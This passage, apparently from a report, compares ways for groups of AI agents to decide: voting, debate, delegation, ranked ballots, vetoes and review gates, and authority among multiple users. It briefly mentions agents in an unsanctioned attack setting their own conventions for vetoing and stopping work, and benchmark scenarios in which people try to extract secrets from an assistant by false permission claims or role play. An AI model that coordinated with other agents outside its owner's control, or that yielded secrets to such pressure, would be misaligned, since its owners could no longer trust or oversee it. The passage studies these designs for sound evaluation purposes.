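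Choi and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3 per cent on school mathematics and the best debate 94.0. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on most tests. Debate beat the vote on medical questions, 84.2 per cent to 82.4, when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

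Choi and colleagues also found a reason why debate had looked better in earlier work. The program that extracts an answer from a model's text can miss a right answer in an unexpected format. With an extraction method from an earlier study, debate scored 75.3 per cent on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 and voting 94.0.

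### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also explain these results with a theorem. They model debate as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In their model, an agent holds a number for each possible answer, and its chance of giving that answer is the number's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one for every time it sees an answer, its own included. Let *a* be the agent's number for the right answer, *S* its total over all answers, and *p* = a/S its chance of being right. If it reads *N* answers, and the agents who gave them are right with average probability *p*, it expects to see *Np* right answers. Its expected chance of being right in the next round is

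(a + Np) / (S + N) = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p.

Suppose each of five identical agents starts with a total weight of five, with three on the right answer, so that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each agent then sees all five answers and adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. On average three of the five answers will be right, so the new chance is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), again 60 per cent. The chance rises to 80 per cent if all five are right and falls to 40 per cent if only one is. Over many debates the rises and falls cancel out.

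The theorem concerns the accuracy of a single agent. Debate can make the vote less accurate even though it does not make the individual agents less accurate. In this example, five agents who vote before debating are right 68.3 per cent of the time, as in Condorcet's formula. After one round of debate they all hold the same numbers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them. Averaged over the six possible first rounds, the vote after debate is right 66.7 per cent of the time.

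The result depends on who reads whom. Choi and colleagues prove the result for identical agents that all read one another, for agents that read only themselves, and for separate groups of identical agents. The proof no longer applies if each agent reads only its neighbours on a line or a ring, because the neighbours' average can come to differ from the agent's own chance. If the agents differ but all read one another, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale when every agent starts with the same total.

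The model also makes a stronger assumption, that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If one agent quotes an official notice that the union has called off the strike, the other four should change their minds even though they outnumber it. The model doesn't include such messages, so we can only learn from experiments whether real language models also respond to reasons.

In the fully connected debates, the results fit the martingale model on four of the seven tests, where the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents moved by about a percentage point or less between the first and fifth rounds. On the other three it fell, from 54.0 to 49.4 per cent in arithmetic, from 77.4 to 72.9 in school mathematics and from 49.4 to 40.5 in formal logic. A martingale has no downward trend on average, so debate seems to have made the agents less accurate on these three tests.

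By the same argument, debate should improve if agents are more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues kept every right answer fixed once an agent had given it, accuracy rose sharply, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance. In a practical version, agents tended to keep or adopt the previous round's majority answer. This raised Qwen's average in two-round debates from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the 76.9 per cent for a vote with no debate.

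Nguyen and colleagues had more success by changing what the agents read. They showed each agent the previous majority answer and a score for how uncertain each reply was. A separate agent then picked the replies that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, and passed them on unchanged. On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this filtered debate beat a majority vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average over six tests. Ordinary debate also beat the vote on two of the four models.

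These results show that debate can help. But the filtered debate needs more rounds and an extra agent, and the owner could use the same computation for more samples or a larger model. Until someone compares these options with equal computation, a vote without debate is the sensible starting point.

### Ranked ballots

Another way to improve a vote is to collect more information on each ballot. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems of language-model agents. Most of those that made a collective decision either left it to one agent or used *plurality*, which counts only first choices. None of the systems that voted used a ranked ballot.

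Suppose nine agents rank a taxi, a tram and the metro by how quickly they expect each to reach the office. Four rank them taxi, tram, metro. Three rank them tram, metro, taxi, and two rank them metro, tram, taxi. The taxi wins under plurality with four votes, although five agents rank the tram above it. Under the *Borda count*, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. The tram wins with 12 points, against 8 for the taxi and 7 for the metro.

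Zhao and colleagues asked ten copies of a model to rank the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, then applied plurality and five ranked rules to the ballots. They tested eight models on three benchmarks. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between the rules is still informative. The Borda count with Llama 3-8B had the largest gain of any ranked rule over plurality, at 2.3 points. With GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a ballot picked at random was right 75.6 per cent of the time. Plurality reached 82.5 per cent, and each of the five ranked rules 81.9.

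Ranked rules may help so little because the question has one right answer and the voters are copies of the same model. A voter's second choice is good evidence of what that voter would accept, which matters when people vote on their preferences, but it is much weaker evidence of which answer is true. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the Borda count ruled out bad answers better than plurality did, so it could suit an owner who needs a shortlist.

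Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the ballots to one more agent, which then decided alone. This agent usually did worse than a count of the same ballots, although in theory an informed decision-maker can always match a vote. With Llama 3-8B on a science test, it scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 71.3 for plurality voting. It saw how the other agents had ranked the answers but not their reasoning, so it had little to use beyond the rankings, and a simple program can count those more dependably than a language model. It was also easy to mislead. When they gave it random ballots, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 69.7 to 39.5 per cent.

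Voting rules were more robust. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most kept their accuracy until about four of the ten voters were voting at random. Random votes are a mild failure, though, because they spread over all the answers, while four agents that share one mistake need only two more votes to win.

### Delegation among samples of one model

Plurality voting gives a confident answer and a wild guess the same weight. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tried delegated voting as a remedy in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*. Every vote in their system comes from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so no voter can gain by passing its vote on dishonestly, as an agent from a competing firm might.

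The model answers each question 128 times. The system divides the answers into 16 groups of eight, and each group's vote goes to its most common answer. The vote's weight depends on how well the eight answers agree. It has full weight if all eight are the same, about 65 per cent if they split five to three, and very little if they scatter over many answers. The weight is one minus the *entropy* of the group's answers, a standard measure of how spread out they are, scaled to run roughly from zero to one.

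The group passes the rest of its vote to other groups with similar reasoning. To compare the explanations, a second model turns each one into a list of numbers, much as a router does with queries. The lists for any one question are all similar, so the system subtracts their average before comparing them. A group that receives part of a vote keeps some of it for its own answer and passes on the rest in the same way. This continues until every vote is assigned to an answer.

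On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, delegation was right on 42.2 per cent and the majority of the groups on 40.7 per cent. At least one of the 16 groups chose the right answer on 44.7 per cent of the questions, so no method that chooses among the groups' answers could score higher. On the questions where fewer than 12 groups agreed, delegation corrected a wrong majority answer 366 times and replaced a right one with a wrong one 185 times.

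### When delegation overturns a majority

Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for when delegation changes the result. Suppose *k* groups back answer A and a smaller number *m* back answer B, with *n* = *k* + *m*, and all groups on the same side behave alike. A group on side A keeps a share α_A of any vote it holds and passes on the rest, of which a share λ_A goes to groups on side B. For a group on side B, α_B is the share it keeps, and λ_B is the share of the rest that goes to side A.

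Let *u* be the chance that a vote starting on side A ends up on answer A, and *v* the same chance for a vote starting on side B. In one step, side A sends t_A = (1 − α_A)λ_A of a vote across to side B, and side B sends t_B = (1 − α_B)λ_B to side A. This gives two equations:

u = α_A + (1 − α_A − t_A)u + t_A v

v = (1 − α_B − t_B)v + t_B u

Answer A ends with ku + mv votes and loses if that is less than half of *n*. Let r = (1 − α)/α be the ratio of what a side passes on to what it keeps. Solving the equations shows that the minority wins exactly when

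n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

The right side is the majority's lead. The left side is large when the majority's groups hold their answer weakly and reason more like the minority than like one another.

On one philosophy question from the test, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six the right one. The majority groups kept 28.7 per cent of their votes on average and sent 53.4 per cent of the rest to the minority. The minority groups kept 32.7 per cent and sent 48.1 per cent of the rest to the majority. The left side is then 5.43, more than the lead of four, so the minority should win, and in the actual run it did, by 8.94 votes to 7.06. The ten groups had reached the same wrong answer by unrelated arguments, while the other six had used similar ones. If the minority had sent about 52 per cent of the rest to the majority instead of 48, the majority would have won.

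A majority can't lose, whatever the pattern of reasoning, if its groups keep a large enough share of their votes. It is enough for that share, α_A, to be at least n/(n + k − m), where n is the total number of votes, k is the number for the majority and m is the number for the minority. For a majority of 12 to 4, the threshold is two-thirds. Across 7,688 of the less one-sided questions, this condition correctly predicted the result of the full calculation 96.5 per cent of the time.

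The condition predicts which answer will win, but that answer may be wrong. On one engineering question, seven groups backed the right answer and seven backed a wrong one. The samples behind the wrong answer agreed more closely within their groups, so delegation chose it. Agreement works as a measure of confidence only if the model tends to be more consistent when it is right.

In this experiment, when one group was right and the other wrong, the right one was more consistent about 70 per cent of the time. Asking the model whether its own answer was true did worse than chance, at 47 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also found stated confidence unreliable. Their gpt-oss agents reported 79 per cent confidence on average but were right 52 per cent of the time. With Gemma 4 31B, choosing the most confident agent did worse than choosing at random, by 5.6 points on one benchmark and 11.2 on another.

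Two features of the comparison weaken the evidence for delegation itself. Sakai and colleagues counted a tie between groups as a wrong answer for the majority vote, so part of the 1.5-point gain may come from breaking ties. They also report no score for a simpler vote that weights each group by its consistency, without delegation. That vote would have kept the wrong answer in the philosophy question, but one example can't show how much delegation adds over thousands of questions. The gain also comes from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. An owner who can run 128 samples of a small model should first test how well a larger model does with one answer.

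### When to overrule a majority

The agents in He and colleagues' experiment split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them, about a quarter. Always siding with the dissenter would have given the wrong answer on the other 511. He and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the cases in which the dissenter was right.

The classifier is a set of decision trees, which is much smaller and simpler than a language model. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it brought in new arguments and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of these by rating the arguments without seeing the right answer. The classifier overruled the majority 48 times and was right in 39 of those cases. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points, out of a possible gain of 10.

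When GPT-4o itself judged the debates, it corrected 70 wrong answers but changed 94 right ones to wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. He and colleagues suggest that the judge shared the debaters' blind spots. It also sided with the dissenter too readily, overruling the majority more than three times as often as the classifier did.

The classifier's gain may be inflated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With a single threshold for all six, the best gain was 1.1 points. One benchmark had only 33 split votes, so a threshold could easily have done well there by chance. The method also needs several hundred past disagreements with known right answers. The travel firm would have to collect those from old strike warnings before it could train the classifier, and with so many known outcomes it might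 do better to find out which of its agents forecasts best.

### Stopping the count early

To save money, Liu and colleagues ask their nine models in stages and stop once the leading answer has more votes than the runner-up could reach with all the remaining votes. If the first five models agree, the other four can't change the result. If the first five split four to one, the runner-up could still reach five, so the system asks a sixth. If the sixth joins the leaders, the runner-up can reach only four against their five, so the voting stops.

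The method starts with the models that most often agreed with past majorities on similar questions. These may not be the most accurate models, but their order mainly affects how many are queried, because the stopping rule guarantees that the leading answer would have won the full vote. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the method used 5.84 models per question instead of nine, and 4,123 tokens instead of 7,381, with the same average accuracy.

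Even so, the shortened vote used almost nine times as many tokens as one answer from the best model to gain 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. The gain was smaller on school mathematics, where the best model was already right 95.7 per cent of the time and the vote added 1.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the vote raised accuracy from 66.2 to 70.2 per cent.

### When a vote is needed for accuracy

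When answers are easy to check, checking them can work much better than voting. If five independent agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 31.7 per cent of the time. But at least one of them is right 92.2 per cent of the time, and a verifier can pick out that answer. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, much of the gain from voting came from arithmetic problems that a calculator could have checked, or done in the first place.

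Voting is also unnecessary when one model is clearly better than the others. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and four others are each right 60 per cent of the time, all independently. An equally weighted majority vote among the five is right 78.6 per cent of the time, more than 11 percentage points below the best model alone. The firm should route the question to the best model and accept its answer.

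A vote is therefore needed for accuracy only when no verifier exists and no single model is clearly better than the group. The voters must also favour the right answer more often than any other, and make at least some of their mistakes separately. The owner can measure how far each condition holds on past questions with known outcomes. For the metro, the firm could record how often each agent was right about earlier strike warnings, how often most of them were wrong together, and whether the majority was right more often than the best agent. If all five agents read the same two newspapers, having one of them check the operator's own notices instead would probably help more than adding a sixth agent.

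## Approval before action: review gates and vetoes in the historical-institutions experiment

If the firm misjudges the metro strike, it can change its plan until the employee sets off. Other decisions are final once an agent acts on them. Suppose the firm is holding a staff conference in Lisbon, and the hotel agent proposes to pay a non-refundable €40,000 for a block of rooms. If the agent has the wrong week, the firm loses the money. The firm may therefore want other agents to approve the payment first, and it would then have to decide how many of them must agree.

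### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose five agents review each proposal, and each one independently misses a bad proposal 30 per cent of the time and rejects a good one 10 per cent of the time. If any reviewer can veto, a bad proposal passes only when all five miss it, which happens 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). But a good proposal also needs all five approvals, so 41 per cent of good proposals fail (1 − 0.9⁵). If three approvals are enough, 16.3 per cent of bad proposals pass and 0.9 per cent of good ones fail.

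The better rule depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, and the firm loses the full price of the booking when a bad one passes. Blocking a good proposal wastes staff time worth, say, €50 for an ordinary €900 trip and €200 for the conference. The last two columns give the average loss per proposal.

| Approvals needed | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that fail | Loss, €900 trip | Loss, €40,000 conference |
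|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 0.9% | €15 | €654 |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 8.1% | €6 | €138 |
| All five | 0.2% | 41.0% | €19 | €83 |

Giving every reviewer a veto is the worst of the three rules for the ordinary trip and the best for the conference. If one proposal in ten is bad, requiring all five approvals is better than requiring four only when a bad action does more than about 104 times as much harm as blocking a good one. When it does less than about five times as much harm, a simple majority is best.

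Shared errors weaken a veto more than a vote. If the five reviewers all give the same answer half the time, as in the earlier example of agents that rely on one news report, 15.1 per cent of bad proposals get past all five instead of 0.2 per cent. Five copies of one model are therefore a poor safeguard for a €40,000 payment if they tend to overlook the same contract clause.

### Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off

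The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed a similar choice for groups of people in 1962. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, which Econlib publishes online, asks how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. When the rule requires K members, each member expects two kinds of cost. The first, C(K), is the harm that the member suffers from decisions the others make. Buchanan and Tullock call these costs external because other people's actions cause them, but they fall on members of the group who did not agree, and not only on outsiders. The second, D(K), is the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best rule for the member is the K with the lowest value of

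C(K) + D(K).

The harm a member expects from the group's decisions (C) falls as the number who must agree (K) rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, since nobody would consent to being harmed. The effort of reaching agreement (D) rises with K, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining member can hold out for better terms. When fewer members must agree, the others can turn to someone less demanding. For decisions that could do severe damage, such as taking away property rights, C stays high until almost everyone has to agree, so a member will accept long negotiations in return for protection. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision, and find nothing in the analysis that favours a simple majority over other fractions.

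The trade-off also applies to agents, except that their mistakes are another reason to accept less than unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock treat D as the only economic reason to do so, which makes sense for people who know whether a proposal would harm them. The firm's reviewers have nothing to gain by holding out, but they can misjudge proposals, so requiring unanimity blocks good ones even when there is no bargaining or messaging overhead.

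### Seven governments and a single agent

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tested seven multi-agent systems modelled on historical governments against a single agent. Two of the seven had *gates*, stages at which a reviewing agent must approve the work before it can continue.

In the design based on China's Tang dynasty, a planner drafts a proposal and one gate reviews it. If the gate approves, six agents called ministries carry out the work in parallel. If it rejects the proposal, the planner has to revise it. The design based on the US federal government has five gates among its nine stages, and a rejection at any of them ends the task.

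The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol designs are chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. In the Edo design, named after Japan under the shoguns, a coordinator divides the work among four agents that act in parallel. In the Athenian design, seven agents vote on each proposal.

Fei and colleagues ran all eight designs with the models MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two benchmarks. PinchBench has 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email, and ClaweBench has 104 longer, multi-step tasks. Both give partial credit. The table shows average scores in per cent.

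| Design | PinchBench: MiniMax | Kimi | Gemini | ClaweBench: MiniMax | Kimi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han (chain) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet (chain) | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol (chain) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang (one gate) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
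| US (five gates) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo (parallel) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens (seven voters) | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

On PinchBench, the best design beat the worst by 57 to 61 points on every model, and a different design came first on each model. On ClaweBench, the gap was only 8 to 12 points. Fei and colleagues suggest that on longer tasks the model's own ability to plan matters more than how the agents are organised.

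### What the gates did

With MiniMax, the Tang design scored highest on PinchBench and was the only one with no zero on any task. The gate can explain only a little of the Tang design's 57-point lead over the single agent, because the Edo design has no gate and scored 83.7 per cent, 4.5 points lower. With 23 tasks, that gap is equivalent to about one task.

With Kimi, the same gate rejected as many as 15 proposals in a row. On 18 of the 23 tasks, the system reached its limit of 32 steps without an approval. Fei and colleagues call this failure a *gate loop*. The system averaged 26.7 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for MiniMax, and scored 21.6 per cent.

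The loop may not have lowered the score, though. The single agent on Kimi had no gate, yet it also scored zero on 18 tasks and averaged 21.7 per cent. Kimi did badly in almost every design on this benchmark, so much of the work submitted to the gate may have deserved rejection. The difference in token use is clearer, with the Tang design using about 89,000 tokens per task and the single agent about 4,000.

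With Gemini, the Tang design scored 27.2 per cent, with zeros on 15 tasks, but averaged only 5.6 steps. A proposal that passes the gate at the first attempt takes about five steps, so the gate can't have sent many back. Repeated rejections therefore don't explain the low score, although Fei and colleagues argue that gates amplify the differences between models. The cause may be the execution stage, where all six ministries have to succeed, but they did not test this. If each ministry succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 26 per cent of the time.

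Each of the five gates in the US design works much like a veto. On MiniMax, the design scored zero on 12 of the 23 tasks, and Fei and colleagues attribute those zeros to gates that ended the task. The gates need not have been especially strict, since five in a row would stop 12 of 23 tasks if each rejected about 14 per cent of what reached it.

The Athenian design instead requires approval from more than half of its seven voters before another agent carries out a proposal. The voters have different political outlooks and include a fiscal conservative, a security realist and a civil libertarian. An auditor steps in only if the agent carrying out the proposal raises a dispute. On PinchBench, the design beat the single agent with MiniMax but did worse with Kimi and Gemini. With Kimi it averaged 2.0 steps, which suggests that most runs ended at the vote, before any work was done. On ClaweBench,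 it beat the single agent only with Kimi, by 2.5 points. These results give little reason to put office tasks to a vote, but the voters' political outlooks have little bearing on tasks such as calendar entries, and more relevant reviewers might do better.

### After a rejection

A designer has to decide what happens after a gate rejects a proposal. Outright rejection, as in the US design, guarantees that the task stops, but it wastes all the earlier work even when the fault is small and correctable. Sending the proposal back allows a correction, but the revisions can continue until the system runs out of steps.

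Sending work back can also let bad proposals through. Suppose a planner resubmits a bad proposal unchanged, and one reviewer looks at it afresh each time, with a 30 per cent chance of missing the fault. The chance that the proposal passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 per cent. To prevent this, the reviewer needs a record of its earlier objection and must check that the new version addresses it.

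Fei and colleagues' software includes a third option, a "loop guard" that forces an approval after a set number of consecutive rejections. The 15 consecutive rejections in the Kimi runs suggest that the guard was off or set very high. Forced approval does little harm when the gate checks the layout of a report, but it defeats the purpose of a gate before an irreversible payment, because the proposals that reviewers keep rejecting are the most likely to be bad.

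*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) tests a safer way to end the loop. In all three runs of one test, its prototype gate rejected a deliberately incomplete proposal, sent it back with the missing reference identified, and admitted the corrected version. In a separate test where the fault persisted, the gate rejected both attempts, nothing was executed, and the system escalated the case with the unmet requirement attached. The faults were planned and the prototype was small, so the results show that the procedure can work but not how often real agents would make the right correction.

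### How much the experiment can show about gates

Fei and colleagues ran each combination of design, model and benchmark once. If PinchBench tasks mostly succeed or fail outright, a score near 60 per cent on 23 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Using the same tasks for every design makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but chance could still easily reorder the top few designs. It is unlikely to produce gaps of 57 points. On ClaweBench, where the margin is up to 10 points, much of the 8-to-12-point spread could be noise.

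Kimi had the lowest average of the three models on PinchBench, 23.5 per cent, and the highest on ClaweBench, 51.0 per cent. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the different abilities that the two benchmarks test. But Kimi's single agent used about 4,000 tokens per PinchBench task while Gemini's used 241,000, so a technical fault that kept Kimi from using its tools could also explain the difference.

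The comparison between designs also doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. Fei and colleagues say that only the governance specification varied, but each specification includes the number of agents, a separate written role for each one, and the order of the stages. The US and Tang designs differ in all of these as well as in their gates. To measure what a gate contributes, someone would have to run the Tang design with and without it, keeping the other agents and their instructions the same.

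For the same reason, the experiment can't show that *gate density*, the share of stages that are gates, predicts loops. Only two designs had gates. One had a density of 0.17 and looped. The other had a density of 0.56 but could not loop because its rejections were final.

### Unanimity against an average score

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a study from the Santander bank's AI laboratory, kept the proposals and reviewers fixed and changed only the rule for combining the reviewers' judgments. Six agents, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, assessed six designs for a Byzantine consensus protocol, which lets computers agree even if some of them are faulty or malicious. Each agent looked for a different quality, such as sound proofs, simplicity or low communication overhead. All six designs had already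 passed a set of minimum requirements.

When every agent had a veto, the group accepted none of the six designs. When a design instead needed an equally weighted average score of at least 0.6, the group accepted all six. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the first result, because if each agent wrongly vetoed 10 per cent of acceptable designs, the chance of rejecting all six would be about 1 per cent. The recorded objections show that the agents disagreed about what mattered. Those that prioritized proofs objected to the efficient designs, and those that prioritized efficiency objected to the designs with the clearest proofs.

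The agents then wrote their own rule, which fell between the two. It first rejects any design if another scores at least as well with every agent and better with at least one. It also rejects any design that some agent scores too far below its favourite. The remaining designs need enough support within a limited number of rounds, and the threshold falls each round. An objection counts only if it names a specific technical fault that others can check, and it blocks the design until the objecting agent withdraws it or acknowledges an answer.

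This rule accepted two designs. The agents then proposed changes to its settings, five of the six approved them, and the revised rule accepted three. The protocol is named for this ability to change its own settings within fixed limits.

The counts of zero, two, three and six don't show which rule was right, because nobody had established which designs deserved acceptance. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge this, and also that they ran each rule only once. The study does show that a group of specialists that requires unanimity can deadlock even when each one is doing its job. The compromise also lets the objecting agent judge whether an answer is good enough, so that agent could refuse every answer until the rounds run out, and the design would fail.

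### Dissent without a veto

Under unanimity, a reviewer with a mild doubt can only approve the proposal or block it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested a rule with a third option, which is to vote against the proposal without vetoing it. The proposal passes if a majority approves and nobody vetoes.

In their experiment, each participant received a private clue about whether a proposal was good, and everyone earned a reward if the group decided correctly. When one negative clue was not enough to justify rejection, groups made about a third as many mistakes under majority rule with a veto as under unanimity, mostly because they accepted more good proposals. When one negative clue was enough, the two rules did not differ significantly. In *Get rid of unanimity rule* (2018), the same economists prove that majority rule with a veto is superior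 to the usual unanimous rules.

Their test for whether a single negative clue should settle the matter applies directly to the firm's five reviewers. One rejection should outweigh four approvals if

P(reject | bad) / P(reject | good) > (P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad))⁴.

With the rates assumed earlier, the left side is 0.7/0.1 = 7 and the right side is (0.9/0.3)⁴ = 81, so the lone objection should lose. This version of the test assumes that good and bad proposals are equally common and that both mistakes are equally harmful. If only one proposal in ten is bad, the objection should win when a bad action is more than 9 × 81/7, or about 104, times as harmful as blocking a good one, the same threshold as before.

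Suppose one reviewer compares the dates in the contract with the dates of the conference. It also catches 70 per cent of bad proposals but rejects only one good proposal in a thousand. Its objection has a ratio of 700, well above the 81 for four approvals. Even if only one proposal in ten is bad, the objection should overrule four approvals as soon as a bad booking costs slightly more than a blocked good one. This reviewer should have a veto, and the others should be able to vote against a proposal but not block it.

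### A veto over a biased adviser

The reviewers so far have all had the goal of making the right decision. A veto can also discipline an adviser with a different goal. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, give the example of a policy maker choosing between a mild policy, an aggressive one and no change. The mild policy is right in one of two equally likely situations, and the aggressive policy is right in the other. The right policy is worth 1 to the policy maker, the wrong one −3, and no change 0. An adviser knows the situation but always prefers the aggressive policy, which is worth 2 to her, while the mild one is worth 1 and no change 0.

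If the policy maker approves whatever she proposes, she always proposes the aggressive policy, and his average payoff is −1. He would do better to ignore her and change nothing. Instead, he can promise to approve the mild policy every time and to veto the aggressive one half the time. The adviser now expects 1 from either proposal, so she loses nothing by proposing the suitable one. If she does, the policy maker's average payoff is

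½ × 1 + ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = ¾.

Hu and Lei show in a more general model that no other arrangement satisfying the adviser's incentives does better than a veto of this kind. But the veto is worth having only if the status quo is not too bad for the principal, because otherwise the threat to keep it would be too harmful to carry out. The two sides' interests must also differ enough, because otherwise the principal can pick the option that is best on average.

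The veto rate in the example has to be exactly right. At 60 per cent the adviser would always propose the mild policy, and at 40 per cent always the aggressive one, so the policy maker would learn nothing from her proposals. A firm is unlikely to know an outside agent's preferences so precisely, so the result is more useful as a warning that a veto holder needs an acceptable alternative. If the conference is next week and no other hotel has rooms, the firm can't credibly threaten to refuse the hotel agent's proposal.

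### Who should hold a veto, and how a refusal should end

A veto is needed for accuracy only when a mistake does far more harm than a delay, or when one reviewer's objection is much stronger evidence than the others' approval. If the firm can undo the action, it may not need a veto. Requiring all five approvals for the conference booking still leaves an average loss of €83 per proposal. With a refundable rate and no review, one booking in ten would have to be redone at a cost of €200, which averages €20 per booking. The firm would therefore save money by paying up to about €63 more for the refundable rate, provided that someone notices a mistake before the cancellation deadline.

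When the firm needs a veto, it is often best to give it to a fixed check. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) measures how often different methods keep false claims out of a memory that several agents share. A rule based on the type of source rejected 84 to 88 per cent of false claims, whichever family of models the agents came from. A majority vote rejected none of them with Qwen models and 89 per cent with Llama models, because its decisions depended on what evidence the agents happened to cite. These figures cover only false claims, and a good check must also let true ones in.

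A veto can also be limited to the holder's subject area. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule that names which reviewers can veto each class of change and requires more approvals for riskier changes. If no one vetoes a change but it has too few approvals to pass and too few rejections to fail, it goes to a higher authority.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) examines the related question of when a reviewer should be able to replace an agent's choice with its own. The agent had to satisfy a protected constraint first and then pick the option with the greatest total benefit. Letting the reviewer intervene only when it had evidence protected compliance with the constraint and choices that were already right. Broader powers could do better when the agent often made permitted but mediocre choices and the reviewer could improve them. A narrow veto therefore suits a reviewer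 that guards a limit, such as the budget, while a capable reviewer may deserve more say over quality.

Agents' vetoes over one another are not enough to protect the owner. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* notes that the agents in the unsanctioned attack investigated by METR had set up their own conventions for holding, vetoing and stopping work.

A refusal also needs some form of appeal, since the reviewer may be wrong. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tests voting among parties that share a decision rule and each have private information. When changes needed a unanimous vote, a mistaken party could block a correct one. Vetoes also leaked information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another voted, and worked out that the other's secret limit was about 37, when it was actually 38. The conflicts were resolved when a veto could stand only if an independent tester had re-measured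 the disputed cases. However, the tester always had the true answer, so its success was built in. The reliability of a real appeal would depend on the person or test that decides it.

For the conference, the firm's reviewers could decide on price and location by majority vote, and only a failed check on dates or contract terms would veto a proposal. A rejection would name the clause at fault. If the corrected proposal failed again, it would go to a manager, and no agent could pay the hotel in the meantime. The manager can settle the matter because the firm is paying the whole bill.

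## Conflicting instructions from several users or owners

The agents that book the conference hotel have only one principal, but an assistant shared by a whole office may get conflicting instructions. Suppose a firm gives its staff one travel assistant for the Lisbon conference. The finance director tells it to book economy seats for everyone, and a sales representative asks it for business class. The assistant can book economy without a vote, because the firm has put the finance director in charge of the travel budget. But if three colleagues of equal rank each want a different outing on the free evening, someone has to choose a rule for combining their wishes.

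### One assistant and a known order of authority

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with *N* users as looking for the action *a* with the highest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

among the actions that a policy allows. U_i(a) measures how well the action suits user *i*, and w_i is that user's priority. The policy can rule out some actions altogether, such as showing a salary to someone without permission. Both the weights and the policy come from outside the assistant. Under a strict rank order, the finance director's weight is so large that no number of sales representatives can outweigh it. Their wishes matter only when the assistant chooses among bookings that already satisfy her.

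Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of simulated offices, and used it to test how well 26 models follow such rules. In one test, two to ten users send requests, and each has an authority level from 1 for an intern to 10 for a top executive. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. When requests conflict, the assistant should follow the user with higher authority, and it should satisfy every request that doesn't conflict with another. One score measures whether it picks the right requests, with deductions for wrongly accepting or refusing any. A second measures how many checkable requirements, such as a word limit, it meets when carrying out requests.

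In another test, the assistant guards confidential information and has a list of the people who may see it. People not on the list try to get it by falsely claiming to have permission, applying pressure or playing a role. In the third test, the assistant must schedule a meeting when every required participant is free. In half the cases the participants give their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models.

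| Model | Picking requests | Carrying them out | Withholding secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
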